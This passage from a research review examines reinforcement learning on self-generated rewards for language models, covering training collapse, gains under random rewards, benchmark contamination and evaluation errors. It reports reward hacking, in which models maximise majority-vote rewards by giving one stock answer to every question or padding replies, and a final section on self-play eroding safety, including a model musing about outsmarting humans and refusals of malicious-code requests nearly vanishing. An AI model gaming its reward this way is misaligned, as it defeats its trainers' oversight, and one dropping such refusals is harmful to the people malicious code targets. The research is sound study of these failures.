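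For a self-generated reward to achieve this, the answer has to follow from what the weights and the question already contain, and the right solution has to appear during training. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing from more than 99% of groups of eight samples. When it does appear, the reward has to rank it above the wrong ones, which a majority vote cannot do if the right answer appears once and a wrong answer appears twice. Progress on easier problems may make solutions to harder ones more likely to appear. Self-play results in theorem proving suggest this can happen, but in that work the rewards for proofs depended on the proof checker Lean.

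## Why training on self-generated rewards collapses, and what delays it

During long training, accuracy often rises, peaks and then falls, sometimes to below its starting level, while the self-generated reward keeps climbing. The convergence theorem predicts instead that each question settles on the answer the model initially gave most often. If that happened, accuracy would level off near that of the model's original majority vote, and long training would do limited harm.

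### The same answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* examines one such decline in detail. Its method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses a majority-vote reward on ordinary training questions. In each update, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 questions. The researchers trained separate copies on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 older AIME problems, and on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a site for competition training. They compared the average scores of these copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC with those of copies trained on the true answers.

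At its peak, each self-rewarded copy scored about twice as high as the untrained model. With the MATH and AIME problems, this peak roughly matched that of training with true answers. On DAPO, both kinds of training improved the model at a similar rate at first, but Self-Rewarded Training peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the score that true answers eventually produced, and accuracy then fell steeply. The copy trained on MATH also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

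As accuracy dropped, the reward jumped and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost every question.

This behaviour is optimal under the reward because a majority vote compares only answers to the same question. If all 32 responses to a question end with the answer 1, they all earn full marks, and the model can repeat this on every question. A model that solved every problem would earn exactly as much, as would one that gave each question its own fixed wrong answer. The model learns whichever of these is easiest to reach, and always ending with the same number takes far less skill than solving competition problems. The text before the final answer can be nonsense because it has no effect on the vote. The KL penalty is too weak to help much. With the coefficient of 0.001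 used here, a divergence of 100 nats would subtract only 0.1 from a reward that can be as high as 1.

The peak on DAPO came before the model had finished its first pass through the data, since 600 updates cover at most 9,600 questions. The growing agreement among its answers must therefore have come from habits that carried over between questions, not from repeated practice on the same ones. Some of those habits, such as reasoning better or finishing the answer, also raise accuracy, but the habit of giving a stock answer carries over just as well without raising it.

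### Three ways to fail

He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on DAPO, and found three patterns of failure. Accuracy declined slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but did not collapse within one pass. Raw probability made the answers very short. Token entropy and length-normalised log-probability led the model to pad its answers with repetitive text.

The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices in one long run, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of these rewards, not an engineering problem. The evidence is strong for small base models, but some other models last much longer.

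In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested confidence rewards on programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers, on 6,753 problems. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, slightly above the 15.4% that GRPO with real tests reached after 100 updates. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four confidence rewards, ending at 9.3% with self-certainty.

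Answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by update 100, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO with tests. These rewards are averaged over the whole answer, so they don't directly favour short answers, but text that compares different approaches contains many low-confidence words, and leaving it out probably raises the average. The number of words associated with reasoning fell by more than half.

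The same reward can also make answers either too long or too short. In runs that continued past 150 updates, three of the four rewards led to answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum length. With fewer samples per problem, the same three led to short answers.

Training on self-certainty raised the model's confidence in right and wrong programs alike. By update 105, confidence distinguished them less well than it did after training with tests. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite with Intuitor in mathematics. Optimising an initially informative reward can therefore make it less informative.

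One larger model, Qwen3-4B, was an exception, as its accuracy had not collapsed after 105 updates with self-certainty. It scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% when trained using GRPO and real tests. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the scores were nearly equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

### Better formatting, then weaker reasoning

Damage can begin unnoticed while performance is still improving. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 updates, less than half a pass through the data. Performance then declined, sometimes to below its starting level.

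For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers counted right answers on MATH500 separately from correctly formatted ones.

| Updates | Right answer in the right format | Right answer in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but according to its breakdown that is the number of wrong answers. The model found no more right answers after 20 updates than before training, and 30 fewer after 40. An ordinary test, which requires both the right answer and the right format, would instead show a gain of 28 problems after 20 updates and almost no change after 40.

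Zhang and colleagues link the later losses to words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in the reasoning. A model tends to be uncertain where such words occur, so lowering entropy discourages them. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell by more than a third over 80 updates. Using fewer of them may at first help a model that rambles, because it is more likely to finish within the length limit, but later the model may stop checking its first idea. This explanation fits the timing, but the researchers did not test it by restoring the words.

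Instruct models gained little from this training, and some got worse. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruct version in different proportions and trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruct weights started with an entropy of at least 0.49 and improved substantially. A mixture with 20% started at 0.44 and hardly improved, like the instruct model, which started at 0.38. The researchers conclude that these methods need a model with high initial entropy. But mixing in instruct weights probably also improves formatting, which would leave less for the training to fix.

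Qwen2.5-Math, which had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, kept improving throughout. The model's competence at the task therefore matters as well as its initial entropy.

### Collapse as a test of a base model

High initial entropy also seems to make a model less stable. He et al. used a majority-vote reward to train both base models and versions that had already received further training, all on DAPO. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero within 200 updates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates, while its instruction-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. In both families, the base model started with higher entropy. A base model may therefore have more to gain early in training but collapse sooner.

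The researchers used this difference to design a test for choosing a base model. The test uses the Model Collapse Step, which is the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote training. Reward accuracy gets that low when nearly all the samples for each question agree on a wrong answer, so almost every reward of 1 should have been 0.

Developers usually compare base models by running full reinforcement learning on each. Across seven Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, those that collapsed later on self-generated rewards gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with true answers. The step at which a model collapsed (its Model Collapse Step) predicted these gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. It also avoids a weakness of pass@k on multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses enough times will almost certainly get the right answer.

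To reduce the computation the test needs, He and colleagues chose settings that speed up collapse. The seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. They estimate that the test required generating 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for one pass of ordinary training on every model. The update counts fall into two widely separated clusters, so the test may be better at telling strong candidates from weak ones than at ranking similar models.

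He and colleagues also say the test needs no true answers. The training uses none, but measuring reward accuracy requires them. Developers without an answer key would need another sign of collapse, such as the sudden jump in reward seen with Self-Rewarded Training.

### Why more problems can make training less stable

With majority-vote rewards, training on more data can cause collapse, although more data normally helps a model generalise. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, using 600 updates of 32 problems each in every run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions of the smaller runs, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

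Because the number of updates was fixed, the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512 and about once in the largest. He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This gap is modest given how much the outcomes differed, so the direction of the change may matter more than its size.

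Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism of this kind. The theory reduces each problem to a choice between two answers, + and −. The preference for + on problem i is a number z_i, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and 0.5 to one of 62%. It has two parts:

z_i = u_i + λv

The first part, u_i, affects only problem i. The second, v, affects every problem, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v could stand for a formatting habit or a tendency to produce a particular number.

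With three samples per vote, an update pushes z_i on average in proportion to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push favours whichever answer is already more likely. It is zero at 50%, strongest when the preferred answer has a probability of 79%, and weaker beyond that.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −. Their pushes on v cancel out at first, but random sampling soon moves v slightly, say towards +. This strengthens the lean of the + problems and weakens that of the − problems. While the problems are below 79%, a stronger lean means a harder push, so the net push moves v further towards + and the imbalance grows. Once they have passed 79%, the same small shift in v makes the imbalance shrink.

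The outcome is a race between the shared drift and the problems' separate progress towards certainty. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training, so it takes N times as long to pass 79%. Meanwhile v accumulates the pushes from all the problems, so the growth rate of the drift does not depend on N. More problems therefore give the drift more time to grow. Dividing its growth rate by the rate at which confidence rises, and adding up until the problems reach 79%, gives

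total growth: w_end / w_start = e^Λ, with Λ = λ²N · ln[F* / F(a)]

where w is the shift that v causes in every z_i. The minority answers flip once this shift is large enough, which gives a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial random nudge, a is the problems' initial confidence (the absolute value of z_i), F(a) is the push at that confidence, and F* = 0.096 is the strongest possible push. For λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of 62%, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. In Ding's simulations, the numerator was effectively about 2.6, which gives a critical number of roughly 510 problems. The simulated models began to collapse at around 536.

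Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, while raising the initial preference from about 54% to 75% increased it from 189 to 8,740. Increasing the number of problems per update sixteenfold only about doubled the critical number. Simulated models that began above 79% on every problem never collapsed. The theory can thus explain both the effect of dataset size and the earlier collapse of uncertain base models.

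Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Ding trained it to predict whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three, using labels at first and then switching to a majority-vote reward. As in the experiments with language models, collapse became more likely with more problems and with higher initial entropy.

In a second version, Ding ran the network on each input and on the same input with its halves swapped, then subtracted one output from the other. A change that favours + on every input cancels out in the subtraction, so the network no longer has that shared direction. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared direction back, collapse returned, and nearly every run failed once the shared direction had about as much influence as a problem's own updates. This is good evidence that a shared direction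 can cause collapse.

The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. Predictions from measurements of the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse would have been. For one network that the theory rated as practically safe, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. This is partly because the formula treats the connections between problems as fixed, but they change during training. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so nobody has yet measured λ in one to predict the threshold that He and colleagues found.

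A bonus for answering + and − equally often across problems stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned another rule, unrelated to the task, that happened to produce a balanced mix of answers. Varied answers to different questions are therefore not enough to rule out collapse.

### How strong an exploration bonus has to be

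Another remedy is to add an exploration bonus, which rewards variety among the answers to a single question. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how large this bonus must be. Each answer earns −c · log(share), where share is the fraction of the answers to that question that are the same as it, and c is the bonus's strength.

Suppose seven of eight samples end in 12 and one in 20, so that a majority vote gives rewards of 1 and 0. With c = 0.6, the bonus raises these to 1.08 and 1.25, and training now favours the rare answer. With c = 0.45, the totals are 1.06 and 0.94, and the common answer still wins. For a group of G samples in which all but one agree, the break-even point is

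c = 1 / log(G − 1)

or 0.514 for eight samples.

This threshold applies only if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation of the original rewards is 0.33, so dividing by it widens the gap between the common and rare answers from 1 to 3.02. A bonus added afterwards has to overcome this wider gap, which requires c above 1.55. If the model's answers are still varied, c has to be above about 1.38.

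Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 128 MATH500 problems chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They count a problem as collapsed when one answer, right or wrong, makes up at least 95% of the samples. Collapse in this sense is complete sharpening and does not necessarily lower accuracy. After 200 updates without a bonus, 66–79% of eligible problems had collapsed. Adding a bonus of c = 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, but with the same bonus added after the division, 62–77% still collapsed. When they varied the bonus, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

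The variety came with a large drop in pass@1. The last column of the table shows accuracy when a separate reward model picks the best of 32 answers.

| | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | Best of 32, as picked by a reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4 | – | 60.3 |
| Majority vote alone | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept many more correct answers among the samples, but it removed almost all of the gain in pass@1. Even with a reward model picking the answers, the untrained model did better than either trained one. In this test, the bonus mostly preserved what the model could already do. The experiment also does not show that the bonus prevents a late fall in accuracy, because the model trained without it was still more accurate after 200 updates than before training.

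Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a single question treated in isolation, that an exploration bonus that treats all answers alike never changes which answers are more probable than others. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, such a bonus can keep the right one available but cannot make it the most probable. In the same analysis, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model becomes certain, but not whether it does.

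### Which remedies prevent collapse

Most adjustments to the training settings only delay collapse. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the loss of accuracy and entropy for several rewards. With token entropy as the reward, the penalty mainly changed how training failed, producing answers of about 1,000 tokens instead of answers near the length limit. Sampling temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2 both led to short answers and lower accuracy. Selective internal feedback, which rewards an answer only if the model is more confident almost throughout it, also slowed the decline, but its developers did not show that the method stops it.

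Stopping training early avoids the collapse if someone can tell when accuracy has peaked. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, and holding back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, was enough to find the peak. This required the true answers to those problems, because the self-generated reward is still rising when accuracy begins to fall.

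Developers who have some real tests can also switch to them before the collapse. Jin and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for 50 updates, then with GRPO and tests for another 40. It reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as training with tests from the start. When they switched after 105 updates, it reached only 12.0%, though models trained with two of the other confidence rewards recovered almost fully from a late switch. The early switch gave no higher accuracy than tests alone, so its only benefit was to postpone the need for tests.

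Fixing the labels in advance addresses the cause more directly. The Self-Rewarded Training researchers tried labels fixed by the untrained model's votes. They found that these worked about as well as updated labels and also kept training on DAPO stable. A stock answer no longer earns the full reward, because it matches the fixed label on only a few questions. But the labels cannot improve with the model, so a wrong label keeps rewarding the same error.

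The same researchers also kept the updating labels but trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. One version of this filter used the true answers to select questions, while another selected those with the largest initial majorities, without using true answers. Both avoided collapse over three passes, or about 1,090 updates, long after training on the full set had failed. Test scores came close to those from training on all of DAPO with true answers. The filter reduces the number of problems and raises initial confidence, both of which should help according to Ding's theory. The experiment does not show how much longer the improvement would have lasted.

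Test-time training usually involves even fewer questions. Self-Rewarded Training remained stable on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The majority-vote training of He and colleagues also remained stable on 40 AMC problems, and it improved AIME scores. With so few questions, the model soon settles on a consistent answer to each one, and the updates then stop before a single stock answer can spread across them.

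Confidence rewards have no such stopping point, because their scores almost never tie. This may be why training on a small set of problems protects less well against collapse with these rewards. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5 itself, accuracy declined more slowly than in ordinary training, but it still fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward.

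Training on a small set of questions also doesn't correct a wrong majority answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed when trained on just the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Test-time training is still the safer use, partly because developers can discard the adapted copy after it has answered the questions and start again from the original model.

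## How much of the reported gain is due to the reward

Self-generated rewards can raise a model's test scores by tens of points before training collapses. The rise doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward, because hundreds of training updates can also change how a model formats its answers or which of its habits it relies on. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on rewards that contained no useful information.

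### Training on coin flips

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math questions with GRPO and varied only the rule that decides which answers earn a reward of 1. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What earns a reward of 1 | After 150 updates | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 76.4 | 76.5 |
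| The majority answer, on questions where it is wrong | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| A coin flip | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| Any answer written in a box, as the prompt requests | 71.4 | 63.2 |

Random rewards assigned by coin flip raised the score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Llama models and OLMo, a family with public training data, gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It worked well on the Qwen models but often had no effect on the others.

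A gain of 20 points on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence for a self-generated reward if the researchers tested only Qwen models. In the table, the majority-vote reward raised the score by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than coin flips and 3.0 more than deliberately wrong labels. The gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data. Every reward except the true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

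### Clipping and the habit of writing code

The coin-flip result is puzzling because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push each answer down as often as up. Most of the rewarded answers may happen to be right, but that doesn't explain the result, because most of the penalised ones would be right too.

Shao and colleagues suggest that, over many random updates, GRPO's clipping limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% or fall to 40% before clipping stops it. A token at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, so clipping restrains only its falls.

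Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

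Writing code cannot be the only behavior that improves results. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH500. They suggest that less repetition may also have helped.

The evidence on clipping is mixed. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways and saw no comparable improvement within 650 updates, but with other random seeds, scores rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, could greatly raise or lower reasoning scores under random rewards. Two simpler algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left the scores flat.

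In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. The model often improved without clipping, and adding it sometimes made accuracy decline. Clipping may strengthen the model's existing behavior, but random rewards can improve accuracy without it. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds. This also weakens the case that confidence rewards improve accuracy by lowering entropy.

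### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen also completed 42% of AMC problems and 20% of those from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025. The newer Qwen3 showed similar signs of memorisation, so switching to it does not remove the problem.

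To get problems that no model could have memorised, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. The answers often have long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so they used a graded reward:

reward = 1 − ½ × min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true one (the original adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). If the true answer is 50, an answer of 50.5 earns about 0.75. After training on this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards did not reliably improve performance, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

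Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH500. Their new test removes the contamination, but it also changes the task. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as writing the solution as a program, may not help much when the hard part is multiplying long decimals correctly.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a copy of the model that Shao and colleagues had trained on uninformative rewards. On MATH500, training made the correct answers more predictable to the model but the full text less predictable, a pattern that did not appear in Llama. They could also raise or lower performance on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain components in the middle layers.

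This is good evidence that retrieval plays a role, but the study's method may overstate that role. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so any question the model solved through better reasoning would also count as leaked. They used Minerva as a contaminated benchmark because scores on it had changed so much, but when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each Minerva problem, it could complete only 0.4% of the problems. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

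### Prompts, templates and answer checkers

Changing the prompt can produce much of the same improvement without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text around each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points. Added to the starting score of 49.4%, that gives about 69%, within 2 points of the score of the model trained on coin-flip rewards.

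Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Base models have not been trained to expect these markers, and the Qwen base models did much better without them. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model well below the figure in Qwen's releases or in standardised evaluations, and in quite a few cases the trained model also scored below that figure. But the higher figures came from different test conditions, which sometimes included worked examples in the prompt. The trained models might also score higher under those conditions,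 so the comparison shows that the published gains are unreliable, but it doesn't show how large the true gains are.

The program that marks the answers is another source of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that the way a program extracts the final answer can alone shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. *What Broke & Why* describes a Qwen3 model that hit its length limit before reaching a final answer, so the marking program took an intermediate number instead. With a higher length limit and stricter extraction for both models, the trained one scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, a difference small enough to be noise.

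### What almost any update can bring out

The remaining explanation is that some models are so close to doing well that almost any training helps. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If n of the G answers to a question are correct, they calculate the average loss of learning signal as

n(G − n) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. This smaller loss helps explain why training on random rewards is more stable for strong models, but not why those models improve. The same formula gives the total push towards the correct answers when every reward is right, so on average the loss cancels that push completely. The formula is symmetrical, so the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct.

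Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the effect of random rewards extends beyond Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 updates on random rewards, before training without clipping broke down. They take this as evidence against contamination, although they note signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and its teacher. On harder AIME questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise links such effects to how well a model can already do a task, measured by its pass@k before training. Uninformative rewards helped the Llama model it tested on only two kinds of logic puzzle.

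Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, followed one model as this responsiveness developed. They took saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training and gave each 500 updates. They tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers cannot explain any gains. Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3. Shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mix of text, random rewards added 26.8 points.

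Mao and colleagues then trained two versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the size of the gain must depend on the model being trained, not only on the quality of the answers.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they also removed the instruction. Neither version of the training data contained a problem to solve, so the model probably learned to respond better to the instruction. They acknowledge that what it learned could be shallow, such as a more reliable way of writing out answers.

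The gains varied widely. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point figure ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four, on average, finished close to where they had started. Across twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Nobody could have identified the highest-scoring runs without true answers.

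Each explanation has some support. Contamination and poor prompts inflate Qwen's results on older benchmarks, but the OLMo-2 results show that random rewards can also bring out an existing ability on new problems. Whether that ability emerges in a given run depends on chance, and clipping may reinforce it once it does.

### How confidence and agreement rewards fare

The first papers on confidence and agreement rewards came out before Shao and colleagues posted their results with coin-flip rewards in June 2025, so a random-reward run was not yet an obvious control. Comparing the earlier papers' scores with the coin-flip results is a rough substitute. Agarwal and colleagues' entropy reward took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 70.8% on MATH500, the same score as coin-flip rewards, and RLSC took it to 72.6%. The training data and test conditions differed, but neither result clearly beats random rewards. TTRL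 reached 83.4%, though it trained on the test questions.

Several papers used other controls. Intuitor and TTRL have the most convincing results on Llama, although tests by Shao and colleagues make TTRL's result look less dependable. On Llama, selective internal feedback gained only about a tenth as much as on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the entropy reward barely worked. Adding worked examples to the untrained model's prompt accounted for most of EMPO's gain on MMLU-Pro. The work on one-shot entropy minimisation has the most thorough control for contamination, a model pretrained on text without the test problems, but this control does not rule out a gain from formatting.

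Agreement rewards contain information about correctness, but it is hard to tell how much of that information is needed to train Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500 even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. It learned nothing with 50% reversed, where the right and reversed rewards cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. A majority vote that is often wrong could therefore look almost as good as an answer key on Qwen and fail on Llama.

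### An experiment that would isolate the reward

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including uninformative rewards as a control. A coin flip is a loose control, however, because it also changes how many answers in a group earn a reward and how often they all tie. A closer match would be to compute the self-generated rewards as usual and then shuffle them among the answers to the same question. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, two of them still earn 1 after shuffling, but chance decides which. The contribution of the reward is then

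average accuracy with real rewards − average accuracy with shuffled rewards

Researchers would also need to search equally hard for a good prompt for the untrained model and for each trained one. Suppose the untrained model scores 50% with its default prompt and 62% with the best one found. With the best prompts found for them, a model trained on shuffled rewards scores 65% and one trained on the real rewards scores 71%. A paper could report a gain of 21 points, but 12 of them would come from the prompt, 3 from training regardless of the reward, and 6 from the reward.

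The test problems should be newer than the model, and at least one of the models should have searchable public training data. Researchers should fix the number of updates in advance, because the table of coin-flip results shows that the ranking of rewards can change between 150 and 300 updates. Runs should also be long enough to reveal late failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward, and by update 846 it could work out a correct result and still give 0 as its final answer.

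Each version of the experiment would need many runs. If final scores vary as much as they did in the eight OLMo-2 runs, the average of eight runs would have a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to detect a 6-point contribution. Using the same seeds and questions for the real and shuffled runs would reduce this noise, as would choosing models whose scores vary less when trained on random rewards.

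Even if real rewards clearly outperform shuffled ones, the reward may favour a habit that happens to help, such as writing code, rather than correct answers. Shao and colleagues rewarded that habit directly, giving 1 to any answer that contained the word "python", and within 20 updates Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in over 99% of its answers. If a confidence reward does no better than a rule like this, its advantage over shuffled rewards may come from encouraging the habit and not from favouring correct answers.

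## How self-training changes a model's safety behaviour

Self-training changes weights that also affect how a model responds to requests for malware or help with a crime, and tests of mathematics and coding don't measure this effect. Zhao, Wu and colleagues reported an early warning sign with Absolute Zero, their self-play method in which a model writes its own tasks and a Python interpreter checks the answers. In what they called an "uh-oh moment", their Llama-3.1-8B model reasoned while writing a task that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

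One transcript is weak evidence about what training does. The model was acting as the proposer, which gets more reward when the solver usually fails, so talk of outwitting whoever attempts the task nearly describes its role. Language models also pick up dramatic phrases from pretraining text. To link such remarks to self-play, researchers would have to count them in large samples of transcripts from before and after training, because a single example can't show whether their rate changed.

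### Absolute Zero models before and after training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic comparison of four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on coin flips.) HarmBench contains 400 requests for harmful help, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code, and the researchers gave it only to the Coder models. The first three columns show the percentage of responses that an automated judge rated safe, and the last shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

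| Starting model, before → after self-play | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench was 18 requests and could be chance, but the drops on SALAD-Bench are far too large for that, given the size of the test. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-play and one afterwards. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and measured HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually.

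None of the four started as an instruct model, so they had less safety training to lose than a released chatbot. A base model can do well on some of these tests by rambling, because a reply that gives no real help may count as safe. The HEx-PHI scoring is especially lenient, since the researchers counted every response as safe unless it received the worst of five grades. Part of the decline may therefore come from the models getting better at following instructions of any kind. The RedCode-Gen result is harder to explain this way, because only a clear refusal counts as safe there.

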